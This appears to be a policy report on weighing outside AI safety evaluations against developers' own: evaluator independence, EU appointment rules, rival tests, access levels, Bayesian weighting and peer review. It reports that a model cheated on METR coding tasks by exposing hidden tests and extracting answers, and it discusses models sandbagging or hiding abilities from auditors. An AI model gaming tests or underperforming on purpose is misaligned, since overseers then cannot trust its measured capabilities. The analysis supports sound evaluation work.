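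Some evidence from outside AI suggests that payment arrangements affect audit results. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, cite an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid the auditors who checked their pollution. Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone.

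Koivula and Tlaie propose a similar pool for AI. The leading companies would each contribute about 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, and an independent non-profit would choose and pay the assessors. No company could then punish an assessor by hiring someone else. But the industry would still supply most of the money, and each company would control access to its own models unless the law required it to grant access.

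Illinois's SB 315 (2026) requires large developers to hire a third party each year for an "independent audit" of whether they comply with the law's main requirements. The auditor is independent in that it is a separate organisation, but the developer still chooses it, as is usual.

Stein and colleagues examined nine American inspection and audit systems and found that government bodies did more of the work themselves when potential harms were serious and uncertain and the information was sensitive. In aviation, government bodies design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence while the government supervises them. Stein and colleagues recommended that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical AI tests that need deep access to a model. They did not measure which arrangement worked better, and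 they acknowledged that the most independent auditors may be slower and less flexible than private ones.

### Who controls the test

An evaluator that funds itself may still have to run every test on someone else's terms, so checking its funding is not enough to establish independence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by distinguishing two kinds of control. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, how to score it and what to publish. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the tests require. The paper defines an independent evaluator as one that can exercise judgement and publish without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies those resources, and that can run and repeat its tests and keep doing so over time.

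They applied this framework to 12 evaluation projects on AI in Africa. Three researchers coded each project separately from published documents, then settled their disagreements. Two projects reached a high degree of independence, and both controlled their resources as well as their design. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation with a foundation grant, ran one, and a South African university team ran the other on its institutions' hardware with no outside funding. The African researchers behind Uhura, a set of tests in African languages, were only partly independent because they designed their own study but ran it on OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial services, with free credits from OpenAI. No project that controlled only its design was more than partly independent.

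Adan and colleagues warn that this result follows partly from their definitions, because they count the ability to run a test as part of independence. The sample was small, and two of the projects ran no models. The framework is more useful for finding where an evaluator depends on someone else than for proving that such dependence distorts results.

Adan and colleagues also treat a philanthropic grant as being under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, because the foundation can't withdraw it at will. That is reasonable for a single project, but an evaluator that wants a second grant may still care what the foundation thinks of the first report. The ICML mapping gives some reason to expect that several other evaluators are applying to the same foundation.

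Government institutes have these problems too. Adan and colleagues also coded the roles of 10 members of an international network of AI safety institutes in three joint tests between 2024 and 2025. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the last test, but no document shows that it or Canada's institute ran a model in any of the three. The EU AI Office ran tests that others had designed. A report published in the names of ten governments may therefore depend on choices that only two or three of them made.

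A developer that controls the infrastructure may also learn what an evaluator is testing. If a university sends prompts to the developer's servers, the developer could train the model to handle those prompts before the paper comes out. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* (2025) argues that outside evaluation needs privacy on both sides, and that existing methods are particularly bad at protecting the evaluator's secrets. The university, unlike the Commission, cannot order the developer to stop logging its tests.

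### The EU's tests of independence

EU law has begun to set criteria for independence. When the Commission appoints an outside expert to evaluate a general-purpose model, Article 3 of its July 2026 regulation requires it to consider several ties, including any ownership, governance, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider, the Act's word for a developer. The Commission must also consider contracts over at least the previous 12 months between the expert and the provider under evaluation "or any other provider", which includes the developer's competitors.

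None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. The Commission could still appoint someone who did a small job for the developer eight months earlier, as long as it had considered that work. Experts must declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment.

The developer may object to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not qualify. The regulation gives no such right to a campaign group that thinks an expert is too close to the developer. Under Article 4, the Commission can find experts through open calls, a standing list, ordinary procurement or the AI Act's scientific panel. Academics who want official authority for their tests could apply, but they would then answer the Commission's questions instead of their own.

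Uuk, writing for the Future of Life Institute about the draft, called the criteria weaker than those of comparable EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency restricts the involvement of experts who worked for a drug company in the previous three years, and its rules also cover unpaid advice and lectures that companies organise. The European Food Safety Authority requires its experts to declare interests from the previous five years, including investments and research funding. This five-year rule does not exclude experts from the work, so it is not simply a stricter version of the medicines agency's rule.

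The draft did not require experts to declare interests. The Commission added this requirement after Uuk and others had commented. The final criteria still do not name research funding, advisory board seats or free computing power, all of which Uuk had mentioned, although a lawyer might argue that free computing power counts as a shared "resource".

Uuk proposed that until August 2028 people should be able to move straight from AI companies into evaluation work, provided they had no current ties to any provider, because there are so few qualified candidates. This carries a risk for two years, since an evaluator fresh from a company may be slow to see faults in former colleagues' work, but it may still be better than appointing someone who has no ties and knows little about testing models. After that, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would exclude an expert.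 Uuk also wanted evaluators not to take jobs with providers for 12 months after their evaluation work, so that nobody would write a favorable report in the hope of a job offer.

The AI Office is separately developing a system to score evaluators' qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at a workshop on 15 July 2026 and published a report on the event on 21 October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says that evaluators should be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". Workshop participants raised concerns and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence, and the office has said its views may change.

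The scores would apply to evaluators whom developers engage under the Code of Practice. In its June invitation to the workshop, the European Commission excluded the scientific panel and the experts it appoints. A university group that publishes a test on its own initiative falls outside both schemes, so an official who receives its paper has no set criteria for judging the group's independence.

The official could use the scoring system, but it would work poorly for assessing rivals because it measures independence from the provider, and a competitor or a hostile campaign group could get full marks.

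### Tests by rivals

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their internal safety evaluations on each other's publicly released models, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. With some external safeguards switched off, Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models flattered users, tried to preserve themselves or helped people misuse them. It concluded that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better. VentureBeat reported that both companies found OpenAI's GPT-4.1 easier to misuse.

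Anthropic's praise for o3 and o4-mini is more credible because the company had a commercial reason to find fault with them. Its criticism of GPT-4.1 is also easier to believe because it came from the same exercise and OpenAI's own tests supported it.

However, the exercise had advantages that a competitor's uninvited test would lack. Both companies consented, and each knew that the other was about to publish, which may have made them fairer or just more polite. The stakes were also fairly low. By the time the results came out, OpenAI (2025) had launched a newer model, GPT-5, and no regulator was deciding whether to restrict the older ones.

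A government can also be a rival of the developer it evaluates. In September 2025 the American testing centre, then called CAISI, evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, announced that "American AI dominates". The centre was more careful, and MeriTalk quotes it as saying that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations".

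The centre's next major test of DeepSeek drew more criticism. In May 2026 the centre placed a new model, V4 Pro, about eight months behind the leading American models, although DeepSeek had presented it as roughly level with recent American ones. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that the centre probably had its own political agenda. It also cited an independent index on which the gap between the two countries had stayed roughly constant, whereas the centre reported that the gap was widening.

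Critics also objected to the choice of tests, according to takoekino.pro (2026), a Russian-language website. Two of the nine tests were closed to outsiders, and the American lead was largest on those two. On one of them, a hacking test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent and DeepSeek's model about 32 per cent. On a public set of advanced science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 per cent, one point behind Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

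That pattern could mean that the centre chose private tests that suited American models, or that DeepSeek's model had learned from public questions and did worse on new ones. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the private test questions.

The centre would nevertheless pass most checks of independence. Taxpayers paid for the work, it had no apparent ties to DeepSeek, and it needed no permission because the model is open-weight. But it belongs to a department whose head was using the results to promote American products. A European regulator that received the DeepSeek evaluations should probably take that into account, and should be equally careful with a Chinese government test of an American model.

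The centre and the AI companies have reputations as testers to protect, but a campaign backed by a businessman may not. In August 2022 the Dawn Project, an American group that campaigns for safer software, released a video in which a Tesla using the company's Full Self-Driving software appeared to run over a child-sized mannequin. According to Fortune (2022), the group also launched national television advertisements demanding that the US road safety regulator ban the software.

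Dan O'Dowd, who founded the project, is chief executive of Green Hills Software. He is only loosely a competitor of Tesla, though people often describe him as one. Green Hills doesn't make cars, but *NYT Ad Claims FSD Beta Would Kill Millions* (Mihalascu, 2022) reported that it supplies software for BMW's iX. Collision Repair Magazine called O'Dowd a "potential competitor" and could not verify his video. Tesla's lawyers called the tests "seriously deceptive and likely fraudulent" and demanded that he withdraw them.

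According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk 'trash'-talks software CEO's Full Self-Driving slam*, Musk, who runs Tesla, agreed with a comment that critics like O'Dowd, the software CEO, "always have a huge financial interest in a competing solution". O'Dowd replied that competitors are the best source of information about a product because they take it apart to find its flaws. Both points are reasonable, but neither is evidence of whether the car would have stopped for a child.

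Hetzner (2023) reports that Tesla, under pressure from the regulator, recalled cars with the software in February 2023, and that O'Dowd claimed a partial victory. The regulator's conclusion that the software increased the risk of crashes doesn't show that the video was fair or that it prompted the recall.

The regulator could have repeated the mannequin test with its own car and driver. When a test is that easy to repeat, it hardly matters who ran it first. A laboratory test of an AI model takes more time and rarer skills, so regulators will be more tempted to judge it by its source.

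### Whether to exclude rivals or discount them

The best argument for excluding rival evidence is that a rival can mislead without writing anything false. Suppose a competitor runs 20 statistically independent safety tests on a harmless model, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the competitor sends the regulator the one alarming result and omits the other 19, an official who reads the paper carefully may find no fault in it. Giving the paper half the normal weight wouldn't solve the problem, because the official doesn't know what is missing.

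Rivals can also use complaints to impose costs, as drug companies have done with petitions against cheaper competitors. Other professions prohibit some conflicts of interest instead of just giving conflicted work less weight. For example, a company's auditor generally may not own its shares, even if the auditor is honest and the holding is small.

The rule against auditors having a financial stake in their clients makes sense because investors rely on an auditor's signature without seeing the evidence behind it. The public will similarly have to trust the conclusions that Commission-appointed experts draw from confidential records, so there is a good case for excluding people with a stake from appointment. A competitor that submits a paper is more like a witness. Courts hear witnesses who stand to gain from a case, and let the other side question them about it.

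It would also be inconsistent to exclude rivals' evaluations while accepting the developer's own tests, since the developer usually gains more than anyone from a reassuring result. Nobody proposes that regulators ignore system cards, and a regulator that read the system card but refused to read a competitor's paper would hear only from the side that wants the model to look safe. Other areas of law have avoided this. The Environmental Protection Agency had to answer a cement manufacturer's criticism of its tests, and a campaign group found existing data that chemical companies had not reported.

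A ban on evidence from interested parties would be easy to evade, because a competitor could fund a university laboratory that already suspected a problem and let the laboratory submit the paper. Giving rivals' evidence less weight also gives them some reason to hide their interests, but a weaker one, since regulators would still consider evidence from a rival that disclosed its stake. A ban would also be hard to define. Counting any commercial tie to a competitor could exclude several of the most experienced evaluators, and counting any strong opinion about AI would exclude most campaign groups and a fair number of academics.

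An evaluator's stake in the result should therefore lower the weight of its test, but not equally for every part of the test. If the competitor had sent the hypothetical paper with 6 usable answers in 40 attempts, the regulator could ask for all 40 transcripts and have its own specialists grade them without knowing who had sent them. That would remove most of the worry about biased grading. The regulator could also ask for a signed list of every other safety test the competitor had run on the model. Some competitors might lie, but lying in a signed statement is riskier than leaving tests unmentioned. If a competitor refused both requests, that would be a much better reason to discount its paper than the fact that it is a competitor.

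## How much an outside test should count against the developer's own

After allowing for each tester's interests, a regulator still has to decide how much weight to give the university's 6 usable answers in 40 attempts against the developer's 0 in 200. That depends largely on what each team could see and how hard it pushed the model. Finding a dangerous ability, as the university did, also carries a different weight from finding none.

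### What each side can see

A developer has far better access to its model than anyone else. It holds the weights, copies of the model saved during training, versions without safeguards and the logs of its own tests, and it can start testing long before release. It can also afford to test on a large scale. OpenAI reported spending more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. Few university groups could pay for even a small fraction of that.

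The developer also stands to gain from a reassuring result, which can bias its testing even if nobody cheats. Staff with a launch date may check an alarming result three times but accept a reassuring one at once, so most of the remaining mistakes will make the system look safer than it is.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides an outsider's access into access to the model, information about it, and time. Testers with black-box access can send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave each possible next word, and the chance to train it further on the testers' own data. White-box access lets testers examine and alter everything inside the model.

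Testers with deeper access are less likely to miss a danger. A model's written reasoning can show whether it declined a task or couldn't do it, and further training can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts leave hidden. The university group in the example had neither because it used the public product. Charnock and colleagues consider public access a poor basis for measuring a model's full ability, since safeguards can hide what the model can do and request limits may stop testers from collecting enough answers.

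Evaluators invited by the developer often get too little time to make full use of their better access. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week with each. In three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they tend to find only the obvious problems. If they get longer access before release, the developer may keep changing the model, and the version they tested may not be the one the public gets. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators getting white-box access to a closed model, but they relied on public information, and companies may have private arrangements.

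A tester's access limits how much reassurance an outside test can offer. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit of an AI company can support.

| Level | Typical length and access | What auditors can catch | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, black-box access | Abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, any deliberate concealment |
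| AAL-2, moderate | Months, grey-box access, internal documents, staff interviews | Careless practice, favourable results picked from a larger set | Problems outside the areas they sampled, secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Years, white-box access, power to examine anything | Most concealment, large secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion |

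According to the paper, the best practice in January 2026 was at AAL-1, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. Its highly uncertain cost estimates were $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit. A clean AAL-1 audit gives fairly little reassurance, because auditors at that level trust most of what the company tells them.

The university's test would not reach even the lowest level. But limited access weakens its finding much less than it would weaken a clean result, because the group did find a problem. Outsiders also have one advantage. A developer can change the risk without touching the model by changing the software around it, such as its filters, tools or standing instructions. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this problem "configuration drift". A group that uses the public product tests the combination of model and software the public was getting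 that week, which may differ from the one in the developer's laboratory.

### Finding an ability and failing to find one

A single correct explanation of a dangerous procedure shows that a model can explain it, while two hundred failures are much weaker evidence that it can't, because a better prompt might have worked. One valid demonstration can therefore outweigh many failures, so the developer's sample, although five times larger, counts for less than its size suggests.

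A clean result depends on assumptions that it can't confirm, and *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists several. The testers must have thought of every important way the model could cause harm and drawn out the model's full ability. They must also have chosen a task that any dangerous model could do, so that failing it rules out the danger. The developer's 0 of 200 could mislead even if its staff had prompted the model perfectly, because a model that can't help with one way of making a toxic agent might help with another.

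Barnett and Thiergart thought developers might be able to show that they had drawn out enough of a model's abilities when the risk is misuse by people, provided that testers get tools the public lacks, such as a version without safety training. They saw no way yet to show this when the risk is that the model itself acts harmfully, since it could underperform on purpose. They wanted regulators to make developers publish and defend their assumptions, and to halt development where the defence is inadequate. They also believed that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, so their rule would halt a lot of development. A regulator could use their list of assumptions without adopting the rule, and ask the developer how it knows that its 200 attempts were good ones.

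A positive result has this advantage only if the demonstration is valid. Graders may mistake a confident answer for a correct one, or the prompt may already contain most of the answer. Human help can also make it unclear what the model did on its own. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where to find some login details. If the researchers had not recorded that intervention, readers would have credited the agent with more independence than it showed.

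Kapoor and colleagues also point out that a success under favourable conditions shows that something is feasible, but may show little about a typical attempt. They recommend reporting how success varies with the effort or money spent. In the laboratory example, a user who tries ten times has an 80 per cent chance of at least one usable answer if the success rate is 15 per cent (1 − 0.85¹⁰), and a 14 per cent chance if it is 1.5 per cent. But the user also has to recognise the good answer among the bad ones. Expert graders may pick 6 good answers out of 40, but a person of modest skill might not be able to.

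The answers must also give people more than they can already find. The AI Security Institute runs studies that compare people using a model with people using existing tools, such as internet search. If the 6 usable answers only repeated what someone could find in a ten-minute search, the developer could accept that its model gave them and still defend its claim that the model gives no meaningful help.

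### Why the two results differ

Chance can't plausibly explain the gap. When a test finds nothing in n attempts, the upper bound on the true rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3 divided by n. For the developer's 200 attempts, that is 1.5 per cent. The university's 6 of 40 is 15 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 6 to 30 per cent, so the two ranges don't overlap. If the model had been equally likely to give a usable answer in both tests, the chance that all 6 usable answers would fall among the university's 40 attempts would be about 1 in 65,000.

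These figures assume that the attempts were independent. If the university had used four prompts ten times each, and all 6 usable answers came from one prompt, it would have tested only four prompts, and the 15 per cent would mostly reflect which four it happened to choose. The regulator would still want to know that one of the prompts worked.

The remaining explanations concern what the two teams did, and the regulator can check each of them.

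| Explanation | What may have happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | The university rewrote its prompts, persisted after refusals or added a search tool | Have each team run the other's prompts and procedure on the same version |
| Version | The developer changed the model, or the software around it, after its own test | Obtain the exact version and settings of both tests, and repeat the developer's 200 attempts on the public version |
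| Scoring | The teams had different standards for a "usable" answer | Mix all 240 transcripts, remove the labels and give them to new graders |
| Safeguards | One team tested with filters on and the other got round them | Run the same prompts with the safeguards on and off |

The regulator could sensibly start by checking the scoring, which requires only the transcripts. One specialist, spending ten minutes on each, could grade all 240 in a 40-hour week. If the specialist finds nothing usable in the university's 40, the paper loses nearly all its weight. Usable answers among the developer's 200 would show that the system card was wrong, and the regulator could stop arguing about the university's methods.

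Only the developer can confirm which version each team tested, because outsiders usually see a product name and not the exact model. Developers also withdraw old versions. Charnock and colleagues argue that outsiders need continued access to a model after its successor is released, so that others can repeat their tests. If the university tested a later version, both results may be correct, but the system card no longer describes the product people are using.

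Safeguards affect what the regulator should ask for. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* found that companies rarely test their models both with and without safeguards, and argued that either result alone can mislead. If a model gave usable help in 30 of 40 attempts without safeguards and in 6 of 40 in its public version, the developer would have a capable model whose safeguards sometimes fail, and could repair them. If both versions gave usable help in about 6 attempts, the safeguards would be doing almost nothing on this task, and the question would be whether the model should have the knowledge at all.

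If the university simply tried harder than the developer to elicit answers, its result is still valid. The regulator wants to know what a determined person can get out of the model, so the test with better elicitation is better evidence, unless its methods were beyond any realistic user. The AI Security Institute tries to match its prompts to the people it is worried about, for example by taking prompts from recorded conversations between novices and AI systems. A university specialist's prompts, full of correct technical terms, might get answers that a novice never would.

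A developer may refuse to hand over its transcripts. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors already do. A regulator could reasonably do the same with a developer, or with a university that withheld its 40 transcripts. Either side might have a good reason not to send the most dangerous passages by ordinary email, but that would not justify a refusal, because the passages could be sent by secure transfer.

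### When the scoring rule decides the answer

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

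The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same standard setup. On one task it packaged code into its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR (2026) considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

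A company that wanted its model to look harmless could quote the 11 hours, a campaigner could quote the 270, and both would be accurate. A regulator that saw only one figure could not tell how much it depended on the scoring, so regulators should ask testers for their scoring rules and for the results under reasonable alternatives. They could ask both the university and the developer for two counts, one under a strict standard of "usable" and one under a lenient standard.

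OpenAI gave METR the final model, its raw written reasoning and a version without guardrails, which is far more access than the university had. METR still had to rely on the general trend in AI and on other test scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond its competitors. A regulator shouldn't count that conclusion as entirely independent of the developer's evidence.

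A confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to review and approve METR's report. METR had an informal understanding that the review would cover only confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions because of the review. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information, and it asked readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

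METR regarded the model's open cheating as a fairly good sign, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. It thought testers could rule this out only with deep access to a company's internal systems, so a regulator could learn very little on that point from a clean result by outsiders without such access.

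### Developers' figures in medicine

Medicine has a longer record of comparing companies' figures with outsiders' results. Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital record software, sold hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a severe and sometimes fatal reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, about 7 per cent of which involved sepsis. The researchers measured the probability that the model would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it, so a coin toss would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the researchers got 0.63.

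The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap mostly to definitions. Epic had identified cases from hospital bills and dated them from when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned partly to recognise cases that doctors had already recognised. The researchers used a definition closer to the official ones and excluded the model's scores for patients it flagged only after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients. A regulator with both figures would not have had to call either false, but it would have had to decide what hospitals needed, and a warning is of little use after a doctor has ordered antibiotics.

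Epic released a redesigned sepsis model in 2022 and reported scores of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems and found scores of 0.82 to 0.92. This time the outside test broadly confirmed the company's figures, although each health system had first adjusted the model to its own patients. The new model still raised many false alarms. At a setting that caught 60 per cent of cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original model, and 95 were using the new one.

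Epic sells other prediction tools. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 outside studies covering more than 2.3 million patients. Three tools scored below the range Epic had reported, including one that identifies patients near the end of life, which scored 0.76 where Epic had reported 0.89. Another, which warns that a patient is deteriorating, scored 0.79 where Epic had reported 0.80.

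Outside figures can also mislead. In nine hospital systems covered by the review, the original sepsis model scored from 0.54 to 0.72, so a researcher at one could have found the tool nearly useless while a researcher at another found it mediocre. Some studies of other Epic tools also covered narrow groups, such as cancer patients, for whom the tools might be expected to work less well.

A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that drug and medical device studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable results and conclusions more often than other studies did. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. Some of it may not reflect bias, because companies may choose to fund studies of products they already expect to succeed. But a regulator that checks only whether a developer followed its stated method could miss how the developer's choices about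 what to compare and what to report affected the results.

### How far the paper should move an official

Suppose an official who has read only the system card thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the laboratory model gives real help to a persistent person of modest skill. Statisticians call this starting estimate a prior. The official then reads the university's paper and asks how much more likely its result would be if the help were real than if it weren't. Perhaps 70 per cent of competent groups would report a result like 6 of 40 if the help were real, and 10 per cent would report it by mistake if it weren't. Dividing 70 by 10 gives a likelihood ratio of 7.

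The calculation uses odds. A 10 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 7 gives odds of 0.778, which is a probability of 0.778 ÷ 1.778, or about 44 per cent. The official should now be much more worried, but still think the danger slightly less likely than not.

The ratio is only 7, despite calculated odds of 65,000 to 1 against coincidence, because generous graders or a prompt that contained the answer could also have produced the result. Such errors are far more common than a 1-in-65,000 accident, so they determine how strong the paper's evidence can be.

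An official's prior matters as much as the likelihood ratio. The same paper would move an official who started at 1 per cent to about 7 per cent, and one who started at 30 per cent to 75 per cent. The record in medicine is a reason not to let a system card push the starting figure too low, although it isn't enough to set a percentage for AI models. Officials may disagree about the paper because they trusted the developer to different degrees before reading it.

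Suppose a second group repeats the university's test and also finds usable help. The new result has the same ratio of 7 only if the two groups would make their mistakes independently, in which case the odds rise to 5.44 and the probability to about 84 per cent. But groups that repeat a test often reuse the original prompts and grading instructions, and if those instructions count unworkable answers as usable, they will mislead both groups. If such a repeat would confirm a false result 50 per cent of the time, instead of 10 per cent, the second ratio is only 70 ÷ 50, or 1.4, and the estimate rises from 44 to 52 per cent. A group that wrote its own prompts and used its own graders would deserve a ratio much closer to 7.

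The same method applies when a test finds nothing. If the second group had used a test that detects real help 70 per cent of the time, and found none, the ratio would be 30 ÷ 90, or one third. The estimate would fall from 44 to 21 per cent, still twice the official's starting estimate. If the group's elicitation was so weak that the test would detect real help only 20 per cent of the time, the ratio would be 80 ÷ 90, and the estimate would fall only from 44 to 41 per cent.

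Selective reporting can remove most of a paper's weight as evidence. The competitor that ran 20 safety tests on a harmless model had a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Even if its tests were certain to expose a real danger, an alarming result would have a likelihood ratio of 100 ÷ 64, or about 1.6, and would raise the official's estimate of the probability of danger from 10 to only 15 per cent.

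All these inputs are rough judgements, too uncertain to support a likelihood ratio as precise as 7.3. Writing them down still helps, because the developer and the university can see which figure they dispute and offer evidence about it. If the developer thinks 40 per cent of university groups would make such a mistake, it can point to their grading errors.

At 44 per cent, the regulator should weigh the harm that each possible mistake would do. Asking for the developer's records takes little effort and might settle the matter. On a simple comparison of expected harms, restricting the model is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent is at least 1.3 times as bad as wrongly restricting a safe model (56 ÷ 44). At the official's original 10 per cent, the harm would have had to be nine times as bad. The official needs evidence about the likely harm as well as about the answers, because the argument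 that a toxic agent is dangerous enough to justify restriction even at 10 per cent would also justify restricting many untested models.

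## What peer review and replication can establish

An official who puts the chance of a real danger at 44 per cent will want somebody to check the university's paper before acting on it. The official might first ask whether the paper has passed peer review, in which qualified people who took no part in a study examine its methods and conclusions. Passing peer review is weaker evidence than it seems, because the term covers several checks, and the most common, review by a journal, doesn't involve running the test again.

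### Reading a test, re-running it and trying another way

A journal editor typically sends a draft to two or three specialists, who comment on it, usually unpaid. They can notice a weak design or a conclusion that goes further than the results. But they see only what the researchers wrote, so the university's reviewers would probably read a description of the grading and a few sample answers, but not the 40 transcripts. Reviewers often miss errors even in the text they are given. Schroter and colleagues (2008) put nine major errors into each of several papers and sent the papers to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The average reviewer found about three per paper.

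A regulator can also choose its own panel of specialists, give them the data and ask them what it needs to know, such as whether a person of modest skill could have followed the 6 usable answers. A journal editor might not care about that, since editors also judge whether a paper is interesting.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, distinguishes "confirmation" from "robustness" in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Confirmation means checking the developer's own test, and robustness means having outsiders test the same safety claim with their own methods. Confirmation can involve examining the test's design (methodology review), re-running the test (replication), or following the argument from the results to the claim that the model is safe (holistic review).

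| Check | What the checker does | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal review | Reads the paper | Weak design, unclear reasoning, overclaiming | Mistakes in data the reviewers never see, and results the researchers left out |
| Agency panel | Reads the paper and the data, and answers the agency's questions | The same, plus faulty data and a poor fit with the decision | Problems in anything the agency did not hand over |
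| Methodology review | Examines the tasks, prompts and scoring rules | Tests that measure the wrong thing or leave gaps | Mistakes the testers made while running the test |
| Replication | Runs the same test again | Faulty code, biased scoring, results that depend on small changes of wording | A badly chosen test, which gives the same wrong answer twice |
| Holistic review | Follows the reasoning from results to conclusion | Treating a failure to find a danger as proof of safety | Differences between the documents and what the company actually does |
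| Robustness | Tests the same claim by another method | Blind spots in the original method | The reason the two results differ |

In these terms, the university ran an uninvited robustness test of the developer's claim. If a third laboratory now re-ran the developer's 200 attempts with the same prompts and grading, it would very likely find nothing usable. The developer could then truthfully announce that an independent laboratory had confirmed its result, even though that laboratory had tested only the same prompts.

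Re-running the university's 40 attempts would be more useful. The forum warns that a faithful replication may need a near-identical version of the model and complete records of the original procedure, which are often hard to get. Models also answer differently each time. If the true rate of usable answers is 15 per cent, a perfect repeat would produce between 3 and 10 usable answers about 92 per cent of the time. Finding 3 would therefore be consistent with the paper, although a hostile reader could say that the effect had halved. The regulator should decide in advance what result would count as a failure to replicate. Zero usable answers would be a good choice, because at a true rate of 15 per cent that would happen about once in 700 repeats.

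The forum's members decide when to engage outside assessors and how deeply, and the forum's report describes what members already do or have considered doing. It does not cover uninvited assessors, so its terms fit the university's test better than its procedures do.

### What existing rules ask of reviewed science

The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005) requires US federal agencies to have specialists review "influential" scientific information before publishing it as their own position. The rules are stricter for a major scientific assessment that could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year, or that is novel or controversial. For these assessments, the agency must give reviewers enough information to understand the data and assumptions, publish their names and report, and answer them in writing. It must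 normally keep its own scientists off the panel, and examine the reviewers' financial ties to the companies it regulates.

The bulletin's drafters did not treat publication in a journal as enough by itself. They noted that journals vary greatly in how rigorously they review papers, and that journal reviewers often lack the underlying data. They also distinguished peer review from public comment, since the people who know most about a subject may never comment. Reviewers advise on the science, and the agency decides how much uncertainty to accept.

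The bulletin does not cover studies that outsiders send to the government until an agency adopts them. An American agency could read the university's paper, believe it and question the developer without having it peer reviewed. If the agency then announced, as its official finding, that the model helps people make toxic agents, it would probably have to get that finding peer reviewed. The bulletin exempts time-sensitive health and safety information and most decisions to approve particular products. It creates no rights enforceable in court.

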